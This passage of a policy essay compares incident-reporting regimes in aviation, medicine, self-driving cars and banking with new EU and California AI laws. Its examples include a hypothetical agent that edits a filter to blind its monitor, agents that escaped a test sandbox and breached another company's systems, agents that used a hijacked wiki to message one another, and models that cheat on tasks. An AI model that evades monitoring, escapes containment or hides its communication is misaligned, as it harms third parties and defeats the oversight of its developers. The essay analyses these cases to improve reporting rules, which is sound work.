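On 10 December 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 abandoned their takeoff in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when they saw another aircraft being towed across the runway. Nobody was hurt. A trainee controller had cleared the takeoff after misreading the position of the tow on ground radar, and an assistant had passed on an unclear radio exchange. The trainee's coach was also supervising the tower. Investigators found ambiguous labels on a new control panel and an assistant's desk with no radar display. They made more than 30 recommendations, all about the system rather than the individuals.

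Two years later a prosecutor charged all three with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. In 2001 a judge fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. The next year an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no punishment. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022) explains that the offense didn't require proof of fault, so a controller on duty had almost no defense. Under Reason's substitution test, by contrast, many controllers with the same panel and information might well have made the same mistake.

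The usual account is that reports by Dutch controllers then fell by half. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, gave that figure in an article by Moxon in *Flight International*, and SKYbrary repeats it. But a guide based on the experience of LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organization, gives yearly counts that are less dramatic. CANSO's *Safety Evolution Guide* shows the number of reported incidents caused by air traffic control:

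| Year | Reports | Legal events |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 45 | Prosecutor brings charges about two years after the incident |
| 2001 | 36 | Judge fines two controllers |
| 2002 | 26 | Appeal court finds all three guilty |
| 2003 | 27 | |
| 2004 | 45 | |
| 2006 | Not given | Legal protection for reporters begins |

Reports fell 42% from 2000 to 2002. The timing is what one would expect if the prosecution caused the fall, but reports returned to their old level two years before the legal protection began. Controllers may have regained confidence as LVNL campaigned for a change in the law, or the number of actual incidents may have varied. The counts are also so small that a few events make a visible difference.

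LVNL thinks the prosecution also led controllers to report only "comfortable" incidents and to cooperate less with investigators. Yearly totals don't measure either change, so the recovery in 2004 doesn't prove that controllers had become candid again. But LVNL was campaigning for legal protection, so it had a reason to emphasize the harm. In a submission describing its practices, LVNL (2023) calls this one of the only cases in which an air traffic organization has quantified the effect of a prosecution, and an argument that people in many industries make confidently therefore depends heavily on a difference of 19 reports.

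Dutch prosecutors now generally act only after accidents, serious incidents, serious danger or persistent violations, and only where there was intent or gross negligence. They can't use a report as evidence against the person who wrote it, but they can use it against someone else. Four times a year they meet the aviation incidents bureau and the industry to discuss where particular cases fall. LVNL also tells the prosecutors directly about serious events and sends them the findings. When LVNL described the arrangement in 2023, no prosecution in commercial aviation had followed for more than ten years. Dekker asked who draws the line. Under this arrangement the prosecutor still does, but discusses it regularly with the other interested parties.

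### Europe's combined duty

The Danish and Dutch rules influenced the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which requires people working in aviation to report specified incidents and protects them when they do. Individuals normally have 72 hours to report to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the authority. The regulation also requires the employer to run the internal reporting system on which this outside reporting depends.

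Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, stops employers from punishing staff on the basis of a report. It protects the people mentioned in a report as well as its author, which should make it easier to describe an incident involving a colleague. The protection doesn't apply to willful misconduct or to a severe disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility. Each organization must consult staff representatives and then adopt rules explaining how it will guarantee a just culture.

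The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so it protects people who report more firmly against employers than against prosecutors. Even when a report is protected, prosecutors may obtain other accounts of the incident. Switzerland publishes its safety investigations, and a prosecutor used one of them to charge a controller in 2014. A district court acquitted the controller, but a higher court found negligence in 2018, and the controller appealed, according to SKYbrary.

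The European Commission later found that the number and quality of aviation incident reports had improved since the regulation took effect, but so had the workload grown. Its review, available from EU Monitor, also found that readers could sometimes work out who was involved from the circumstances, especially in small organizations. The same would be true of an AI developer. If Larkfield had only two engineers working on its monitor, removing their names from a report would do little to hide who was involved.

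### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralyzing drug instead of a sedative. She had overridden a safeguard on the electronic medicine cabinet and missed several warnings. The patient died. Vaught told her colleagues about the error as soon as she recognized it, and the hospital fired her. The hospital settled privately with the family and didn't make the required report to the state. Federal inspectors investigated after an anonymous tip in 2018, and prosecutors charged Vaught in 2019.

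Prosecutors accused her of reckless homicide. Her defense pointed out that nurses at the hospital often overrode the cabinet, which would make at least that part of her conduct a risky habit. In March 2022 a jury rejected the recklessness charge but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. A judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The aviation roadmap does not generally call for punishing someone who was negligent but not reckless, so the criminal law set a stricter standard than a just culture would have.

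The American Nurses Association had warned that treating medical errors as crimes could discourage reporting. The fear is reasonable, because nurses could see that Vaught had admitted her mistake and gone to trial, while the hospital that kept it from the state faced no criminal charge. But nurses' anger at the verdict, or what they said they would do next time, doesn't show that they reported less. Showing that would require counts of errors and reports from before and after the trial. The Dutch figures suggest that any drop might also be temporary.

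Much of the damage in the Vaught case followed from the hospital's failure to tell the state promptly, although the case is often described as a warning against reporting. If the hospital had done so, investigators could have looked a year earlier at the cabinet and the habit of overriding it, though Vaught might still have faced charges.

### When an outside duty helps

An outside duty can strengthen the position of people inside a company who already want to report. Larkfield's safety manager might struggle to persuade a product team to delay a release for an investigation. With a legal deadline, she can say that the company has 15 days and that she needs the logs today. The engineer may also be more willing to tell her manager about the password, because doing so looks less like disloyalty if the company is legally expected to know.

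Lawmakers can also regulate internal reporting directly. Pennsylvania's 2002 patient-safety law, for example, makes hospitals appoint a patient safety officer and requires staff to report serious events internally within 24 hours. It also forbids retaliation against staff who report. A hospital that waits for information to reach its legal department can't easily comply.

The effect of a legal duty is hard to separate from that of a better internal system. Okafor, Doshi and colleagues (2015), in *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*, describe a simple, voluntary web form for emergency-department staff at two Texas sites. Reports rose from 81 in 2009, the form's first year, to 561 in 2012, or from 0.07% to 0.44% of visits. Part of the increase probably came from staff getting used to the form, but since reporting rose sixfold without a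 mandate, an increase that follows a mandate may not be due to it.

People's views on mandates may also depend on where they work. In interviews for *Factors contributing to under-reporting of patient safety incidents in Indonesia*, participants from independent agencies wanted voluntary reporting to become compulsory. Another participant blamed punishment for the underreporting and thought that leaders should already have understood that reporting was supposed to be blame-free. Both could be right, since a single Danish law made reporting compulsory and removed most of the punishment.

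### Inside AI companies

AI developers' internal reporting is much newer. In a 2023 review of incident reporting, Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues knew of no incident-reporting policy at any major AI lab, although one of them had heard that some labs tracked incidents. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 96% agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to the appropriate authorities and to other labs.

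Some developers have since described internal channels for reporting concerns. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises staff an anonymous way to report suspected breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns about catastrophic risk or violations of the law, with monthly updates to the person who raised them. Like whistleblower laws, these measures are mainly for people who think the company is doing something wrong. Larkfield's engineer has a different problem, because the mistake may be her own. An anonymous form won't hide her identity if only she could have left that password in place, and a ban on retaliation doesn't settle whether leaving it counts as misconduct.

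Developers may depend less than hospitals do on staff admitting mistakes, because computers can record what an AI agent did. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the messages an agent exchanged, the tools it used and changes to its memory. It notes that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum retention period for logs may end before anyone recognizes a slow attack. Even complete logs would show only that the agent used an old password. Larkfield would have to ask the engineer why the password still worked and whether the rest of the team was leaving old passwords in place too.

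## Narrow readings of definitions and uninformative reports

Suppose Larkfield's engineer does tell her manager about the old password, and the company's lawyers soon know most of what happened. They still have to decide whether the law requires a report, which depends on a few words that legislators kept general because they couldn't foresee every way an AI system might fail.

### Two lawyers, one set of facts

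Larkfield asks two lawyers whether to report what happened the night its agent blinded the monitor and slowed the clinics' booking server. Both lawyers have the same facts, including the later hospital admission, but one advises filing a report and the other advises against it.

| Term | Where it matters | Reading against filing | Reading in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | EU AI Act | A slow server and a lost day of appointments are an inconvenience | A hospital admission is serious harm to health |
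| Caused | State laws, loss-of-control clause | The patient's illness caused the admission | A doctor would have treated the patient in time if the booking server had worked |
| Directly or indirectly | EU AI Act | A chain running through a server, a clinic's schedule and a week's delay is too long | "Indirectly" exists to cover such chains |
| Materially | State laws, deception clause | A build job on a slow server is nowhere near 50 deaths | An agent that blinds its monitor could do so during much more dangerous work |
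| Deployed (in the EU Act, "placed on the market" or "put into service") | EU AI Act | Larkfield was using the agent internally | Larkfield sells the same model to customers |
| Aware (in California, "discovering"; in New York and Illinois, "reasonable belief") | Every deadline | The company knows nothing until it confirms who edited the filter | It knew once the engineer saw the gap in the logs |

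Both lawyers could be acting in good faith, and little in the law would settle their argument. DLA Piper (2025) observes that many terms in the EU definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticized them. In California, "materially" limits the law in a second place. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, a risk isn't catastrophic if the harm comes from a model combined with other software and the model did not materially contribute to it. Larkfield could therefore argue about how much of the damage the clinics' badly configured server caused.

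The draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) published in September explains the postponed duty in Article 73 but expressly leaves out Article 55, which already applies. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* also criticizes the draft for assuming that one system causes one failure. If Larkfield's agent slowed the server only because another company's agent was also using it, each company could say that its own agent would have done no harm alone.

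Some clauses also require several uncertain conditions to hold at once. Suppose the lawyer who advises against filing thinks each of three conditions in the states' deception clause is 70% likely to hold: the agent deceived its developer, nobody had designed the run to provoke deception, and the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the conditions are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. She can honestly advise that the event is probably not reportable, even though she thinks each condition is probably met.

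A vague definition also reduces the expected penalty for not reporting. In the earlier example, silence cost Larkfield $300,000 on average, of which $200,000 was the expected fine. If there is only a 34% chance that a court would find a duty to report, the expected fine falls to $68,000 and the total to about $170,000.

### Gaps, strained readings and bad reports

Some events fall outside the reporting law, though critics often treat any missing report as evasion. If Larkfield's agent had slowed the clinics' server without touching the monitor, and no patient had come to harm, California would not have required a report, and only the legislature could change that.

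A reading is strained when lawyers stretch a word to reach the answer their client wants. Larkfield's lawyers might describe the overnight build as an evaluation designed to elicit deception, although nobody thought of it as a test until they got involved. From outside, this looks the same as an honest narrow reading, because the state receives no report either way. One way to tell them apart is to check how the company used the word before it had a reason to avoid reporting. If Larkfield's procedures had always classed overnight builds as ordinary work, the new label is an excuse not to report.

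A company can also file a report that is false or nearly empty. Larkfield would be lying if it wrote that its monitor worked all night. The accurate but incomplete account described earlier, which omits the edited filter, would be nearly empty. Lowering the reporting threshold doesn't prevent either kind of report, because the company has already accepted that the event qualifies.

### Hugging Face and California's threshold

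In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. OpenAI had switched off some safety filters to measure how good its models were at hacking. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own.

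California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena (2026) had already compared the facts with the law's four categories in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Their analysis is not the state's, but it shows how an official could reach the same conclusion.

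Three of the categories require actual harm, and the incident didn't cause enough to meet any of them. The clauses on model weights and loss of control don't apply because nobody was hurt. Loss of control otherwise fits the events best, since the agents did things OpenAI had tried to prevent. The known losses were far too small for the clause on catastrophic risk.

The definition also requires deception, and Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents may instead have used every available means to solve the task without hiding anything, and the public accounts available in July weren't enough to tell which. The hardest condition to meet is materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that can break into a company unaided is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in AI also make it more dangerous,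 and this break-in was far from causing mass injury.

Commentators disagree about SB 53's exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking skills on a contained task, not an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the text, which excludes an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid the clause by running its riskiest work as a test of something else.

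Legislators had narrowed the law themselves, so OpenAI's lawyers did not need a strained reading of it. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the bill, late amendments added a requirement of death or bodily injury to the clauses on model weights and loss of control. Without that requirement, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that agents loose in another company's systems were under control.

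Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that the law was still strong but that the work wasn't finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, his earlier and broader bill, instead of vetoing it.

### The same incident under EU law

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act made this incident reportable but may not make future ones reportable. The EU and California laws differ first in the kinds of harm they cover. The EU definition includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, so an incident can qualify even if nobody is injured. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting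 serious cybersecurity breaches. An intrusion into another company fits that description much better than it fits anything in SB 53.

Future incidents could escape the EU's reporting duty if the models involved have not been released. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market. OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was a research model it never released. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and if it was on the European market by then, OpenAI already had a duty to report serious incidents involving it. A developer could more easily argue that the law doesn't cover a breach by unreleased models alone, even if the damage were identical, so coverage would depend on which models an engineer happened to include in a test.

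By contrast, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reads the code of practice as covering a model's whole lifecycle, not just its deployment. But the code is voluntary, so this broader reading helps only with developers that have signed it.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development of models that aren't on the market, but the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes a dispute over what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. A company can argue that the exemption still applies because it planned a laboratory test. A regulator can reply that it doesn't, because the model acted on real systems, whatever anyone had planned. The regulator's reading seems to fit the purpose of the exemption better, which is to leave research unregulated as long as it affects nobody else. The company's reading would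 give the most protection to developers whose containment fails. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to clarify its view.

The Commission has asked questions despite the uncertainty. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations, voluntarily handed over documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In late November, Uuk (2026) was still describing the Commission's questions to both companies in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

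It is also hard to say when OpenAI became aware. According to its technical report, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May. An alert in June didn't stop the evaluation. Neither event was the break-in, so a deadline that runs from awareness of the break-in would probably start in July. But a duty to report near misses would have applied in May, when a report might have prevented the break-in.

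### What OpenAI reported and what it asked for

Two other OpenAI incidents in 2026 show how a company may classify events that do less damage. In one, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and left about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. OpenAI treated this as a research finding, not a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company said neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behavior that developers didn't intend. The code of practice sets deadlines only for particular kinds of harm, and nobody has shown that the wiki posts caused any of them.

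In the other case, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the software distribution service RubyGems in May and had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the service for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the rest. Henning's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* cites a Commission spokesperson as saying that the company filed no formal report with the AI Office. Henning suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" rather narrowly, since it did report the Hugging Face breach, the most serious of the known cases.

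The pattern is suggestive, but there are only three cases, and accounts of one of them conflict. Henning writes that OpenAI didn't report the wiki incident, but according to The Next Web, which cites Reuters, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that a report arrived and declined to give its date. OpenAI may also have stayed silent on RubyGems because it doubted the facts. A company that can't confirm an attempted attack may sincerely believe it has nothing to report, though the researchers' evidence seems a good reason to keep looking.

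On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, calls OpenAI the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

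The amendment's wording would cover the Hugging Face breach, closing the gap that had just embarrassed OpenAI. It probably wouldn't cover the wiki, where no confidential information seems to have been at risk, or the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police. Larkfield's lawyers could also still disagree, with one arguing that an agent with access to a clinic booking server could have read patients' names and the other that it used the server only for computing power.

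One critic, the chief executive Darren Kimura, sees a commercial motive in OpenAI's request for more regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he said that large companies may already have the systems and money to meet such requirements, while competitors may not. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The request could also help OpenAI look responsible to regulators and investors after the breach.

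Kimura's point applies more to the monitoring and security requirements than to reporting, since a short notice to the state costs little. It also depends on which developers the amendment covers, because if it applied only to large ones, as SB 53's fines do, the burden would fall on rivals that can afford it. Even if OpenAI's motives are entirely commercial, a duty to monitor would make it harder for developers to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them.

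### What self-driving companies left out

Companies that test self-driving cars have filed incident reports for longer than AI developers have, and their reports show how reporting can go wrong even after a company decides to file. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving.

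On 2 October 2023 a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over toward the curb with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging. Other manufacturers most needed to know about the dragging, because a human driver had caused the first impact but Cruise's software moved the car afterward.

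Lawyers whom Cruise hired to review its conduct found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise had planned to let officials learn of the dragging from a video, but connection problems apparently kept some of them from seeing all of it. The company paid NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty in 2024. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine, in an agreement in which it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator. These payments total about $2.1 million, probably far less than Cruise lost when the state suspended its driverless permits.

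Tesla has asked NHTSA to treat its written accounts of crashes as confidential business information, so the public data show when and where a Tesla crashed but not what the car did. NHTSA can still read the full text, so the redactions do little to hinder enforcement, but they keep other manufacturers and outside researchers from learning much from the reports.

In August 2025 NHTSA also opened an inquiry into the timing of Tesla's crash reports. The rules required the company to report crashes within one or five days of learning of them, but many reports had arrived months after the crashes. Tesla said the delays came from a fault in its data collection, which it had since fixed. Delays like these can make even complete and accurate reports less useful as warnings.

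In California's self-driving tests, the number of "disengagements" a company reported depended heavily on how it read the definition. Companies had to report each time the automated system failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Drivers also take over out of caution, so companies had to decide which takeovers were necessary. Google replayed takeovers in a simulator to see what the car would have done. Apple at first counted nearly everything and reported about 69,500 disengagements in roughly 80,000 miles for 2018. It also gave the state a narrower count, starting that July, which had 28 "important" disengagements in about 56,000 miles and included only those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation.

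Apple's cars needed help about once a mile by the broad count and about once every 2,000 miles by the narrow one. The counts cover different periods, so they aren't exactly comparable, but no plausible improvement in the cars explains most of the gap. A reader comparing Apple with a company that had always used a narrow definition would have learned almost nothing about how their cars compared, because the difference in the figures would have come mostly from the definitions.

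### Wider thresholds and fuller reports

Arnold and Llerena want legislators to lower the threshold for reporting. They point out that a company often can't tell whether an event shows increased risk until someone has investigated it, so the law shouldn't require the company to know this before it reports. They would include model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, as well as events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or reveal a security failure.

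The drawback of a broader definition is the number of reports it produces. Suppose that in one year Larkfield's agents try to get around a control 1,000 times. In 20 of those attempts they reach another company's systems, and in one of the 20 somebody is injured. A threshold based on injury produces one report, one based on access to outside systems produces 20, and one that covers every attempt produces 1,000. The last figure is plausible. Arnold and Llerena cite METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) expect incident and risk reports to exceed what AI supervisors can handle, though this is a hypothesis.

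A legislature can limit the volume by asking for less about minor events. Larkfield could report its 20 intrusions individually and cover the other 980 attempts in four quarterly summaries. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports for much of this material. For urgent cases, they favor a simple notice followed by a fuller account once the company has the problem under control. But the company chooses the categories in a summary, so it could count an agent that edits its own monitor under "logging faults".

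Lists of examples are an easier way to settle arguments between lawyers about what must be reported. If California's rules had included the example "an agent under test enters another company's systems", OpenAI would have known in July that it had to report. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers had left half of the 20 intrusions unreported because they doubted that the rules covered them. The example would have added ten reports. But companies may treat anything missing from the list as exempt, and a legislature can't revise a statute every time agents do something new. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to refine the rules, so it could add an example after each new kind of incident.

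Required fields improve reports without increasing their number. California requires little more than a short description. Arnold and Llerena list questions a government would want answered about Hugging Face, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how quickly OpenAI noticed and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Answering the last question would have meant disclosing what OpenAI's team saw in May. Specific questions also make omissions riskier. If a form had included a question about whether the car moved after first hitting someone, Cruise would have had to disclose the dragging, leave a conspicuous blank or lie.

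Long forms take time, though. If a full report takes 40 hours, Larkfield would spend 40 hours a year on reports under a threshold based on injury and 800 under one based on outside access. The company also won't know some answers within 72 hours. A form could let it write "not yet known" but require an update by a set date. SB 53 has no such requirement.

Finally, the law could make companies record their decisions not to report, and give the state those records only on request. European data-protection law has a similar rule, which makes companies document every breach of personal data, including those they don't have to notify, so that the regulator can check their compliance. If Larkfield spent 15 minutes on each event it decided not to report, it would spend about five hours a year recording the 19 intrusions that injured nobody, or about 250 hours recording all 999 unreported attempts.

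Such records can end up in court, so lawyers would have the same reasons to keep them bland as they do with investigators' reports. But even a bland record commits the company to an interpretation of the law. An inspector who read a year of entries could see whether Larkfield classed every overnight build as an evaluation or only the one in which an agent disabled its monitor.

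## Over-reporting to avoid penalties

A company that isn't sure whether an event is reportable can report it to be safe. If the law punishes only failure to report, an unnecessary report is often the less risky mistake. Banks have long faced this choice because many countries require them to tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering. A bank has less to lose by filing than a company reporting its own accident, because the bank is reporting its customers' conduct rather than its own.

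American banks have filed suspicious activity reports since 1996. The government left "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't plan around a fixed rule. Banks can be fined millions of dollars for missing laundering but aren't fined for reporting innocent customers.

### When more reports carry less information

The economist Előd Takáts built the standard model of this problem in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). In the model, a transaction has a probability α of being money laundering, and a bank that monitors it sees either a high or a low signal. The signal's precision is δ, meaning that laundering produces a high signal with probability δ and a legal transaction produces a low one with the same probability. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report, because a short form can't convey everything the bank's staff know. It then decides how hard to investigate, and fines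 the bank only if it finds laundering that the bank didn't report.

After a high signal, the probability of laundering is

β₁ = αδ / (1 − α − δ + 2αδ)

and after a low signal it is

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α + δ − 2αδ)

Suppose that 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal about each one is right 80% of the time. Out of 100 transactions, 8 of the 10 laundering ones produce a high signal, and so do 18 of the 90 legal ones. A bank that reports only high signals files 26 reports, and 31% of them involve laundering. If it reports everything, it files 100 reports, and 10% of them involve laundering. The government already knew that 10% of transactions were laundering, so it learns nothing from the 100 reports.

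In the model, the government investigates each transaction in proportion to the probability that it is money laundering. In the last row of the table, the government's chance of uncovering the truth is assumed to be twice that probability.

| | Bank reports high signals only | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 transactions | 26 | 100 |
| Laundering among reported transactions | 31% | 10% |
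| Laundering among unreported transactions | 2.7% | None left unreported |
| Laundering cases uncovered, out of 10 | 5 | 2 |

In both columns, the government has the same 20% average chance of uncovering the truth about a transaction. It catches more launderers in the first column because it knows which transactions to focus on, although the model assumes that intensive investigations cost more.

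### How a fine can be too high

Whether the bank reports selectively depends on the fine. Suppose a report costs it $100 to prepare. After a low signal, there is a 2.7% chance that the transaction is laundering and a 5.4% chance that the government would find out if it were. Staying silent therefore costs the bank about 0.15% of the fine on average. If the fine is above roughly $68,500, this average cost exceeds $100, so the bank does better to report every transaction.

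The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $50 per transaction, the bank will keep monitoring only if the fine is at least about $17,600. A fine between this minimum and the earlier maximum leads the bank to report selectively. As the fine increases, prosecutions rise at first, then drop back to where they started. Takáts calls this pattern an "information Laffer curve", after the economic curve that shows tax revenue rising and then falling as tax rates increase.

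Economists following Becker usually favor severe penalties because they deter crime cheaply. But the bank in this model informs on others, whereas the offenders in Kaplow and Shavell's model report their own crimes. A severe penalty therefore distorts what the bank tells the government.

Takáts also finds that the fine should go down when money laundering becomes more harmful. If the harm rises by 50%, the government investigates 50% more, which makes not reporting riskier for the bank even at the same fine. In the example, the highest fine that still produces selective reports then falls from $68,500 to about $45,600, so a fine of $50,000 would now make the bank report everything.

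Besides lower fines, he suggests a fine-free period for banks that report well and a fee for each report. The fee discourages banks from filing weak reports, which make other banks' reports less useful. The fee matters most when reporting is cheap. If software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, no fine in the example would work, because any fine large enough to make the bank monitor would also make it report everything. A $10 fee would restore a narrow range of workable fines, from about $12,800 to $13,700. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole without weakening the incentive.

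### The American evidence

Takáts tested the model against American figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution for money laundering grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Fines imposed by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions rose by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined.

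This pattern fits the model's prediction, but it also fits other explanations. The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed what prosecutors worked on as well as what banks feared, and estimates of how much money criminals launder are too rough to show that the amount stayed constant. There is better evidence of defensive reporting from 2005, when FinCEN complained that banks increasingly thought they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

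### Inspections and report quality in Italy

A stronger test needs a measure of each report's quality. Italy's financial intelligence unit, which receives the country's suspicious transaction reports, rates each one for risk. In *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used these ratings to study 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to some disciplinary action. The study used a difference-in-differences method to compare the change at inspected banks with the change over the same period at uninspected banks, giving more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones.

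An inspection led a bank to file about 3.6 more reports a quarter, an increase of 18%. Reports that the intelligence unit rated low-risk rose by 1.58 a quarter and high-risk reports by 1.70, and the high-risk share didn't change significantly. This suggests that banks weren't simply filing worthless reports out of fear of enforcement, since most of the extra reports would then have been rated low-risk. Almost all of the increase came from banks that faced a reprimand or sanction after the inspection.

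These results count against the idea that tougher enforcement always makes reports less informative, but they are compatible with Takáts's model. In the model, raising the expected penalty improves reporting until the fine reaches its upper limit, and Italian banks may have been well below that limit. Inspectors didn't choose banks at random, and all four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy or its intelligence unit, the two bodies that carried out the inspections.

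Reporters' rankings of their own reports can be unreliable. Italian banks give each report a risk score when they file it. After inspections, they filed 17% more reports that they scored as high-risk and only 7% more that they scored as low-risk. The intelligence unit found no such shift toward higher-risk reports. The banks may have believed they were finding more serious cases, or they may have wanted to look diligent.

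Italian banks do seem to have over-reported a few years earlier. In 2009 Italy replaced fixed reporting criteria with a "risk-based" system, in which banks judge for themselves what is suspicious. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, Dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) tracked the reports that followed.

| Year | Analyzed reports that the intelligence unit dismissed | Reports received but not analyzed |
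|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 2009 | 20.7% | 12.4% |
| 2010 | 13.1% | 27.9% |
| 2011 | 4.0% | 37.4% |
| 2012 | 5.4% | 7.5% |

Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues infer that banks began reporting on weaker evidence. They attribute the later improvement mainly to a new computer system at the intelligence unit. The unit also increased its staff from 97 to 121. The backlog may have done more damage than the dismissal of reports, since a good report is no help while it waits behind thousands of others.

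The dismissal rate is an imperfect measure of report quality because it also depends on how strictly analysts judge reports. The study's regressions are also inconclusive. According to the text, the estimated laundering rate falls as banks demand more evidence before reporting, but the coefficients in the published table are positive.

### The Dutch exception

The Netherlands made a similar change in 2005 and at first got the opposite result. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) found that Dutch reports, excluding those from money-transfer businesses, fell from 3,102 per million people in 2005 to 1,532 in 2007. In the United States, reports by banks and similar institutions roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007. The Dutch intelligence unit judged 48% of the banks' reports to be suspicious, and annual convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to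 427 in 2007.

Unger and van Waarden think differences in punishment explain much of the contrast between the United States and the Netherlands. American authorities had fined four banks, two of them foreign, between $24 million and $80 million each for failing to report. The maximum Dutch fine was €150,000, and hardly anyone had to pay it. They also argue that a government can't easily copy the Dutch approach just by lowering its fines, because companies in a country with frequent lawsuits and harsh penalties learn to protect themselves in everything they do.

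The comparison has weaknesses. The Dutch government raised the cash threshold for banks from €10,000 to €15,000 at the same time, which would have cut reports under any system of fines. Total Dutch reports rose in 2007 if money-transfer businesses are included. The Dutch unit could also check reports against police, tax and social security records, so some of its success came from its own filtering.

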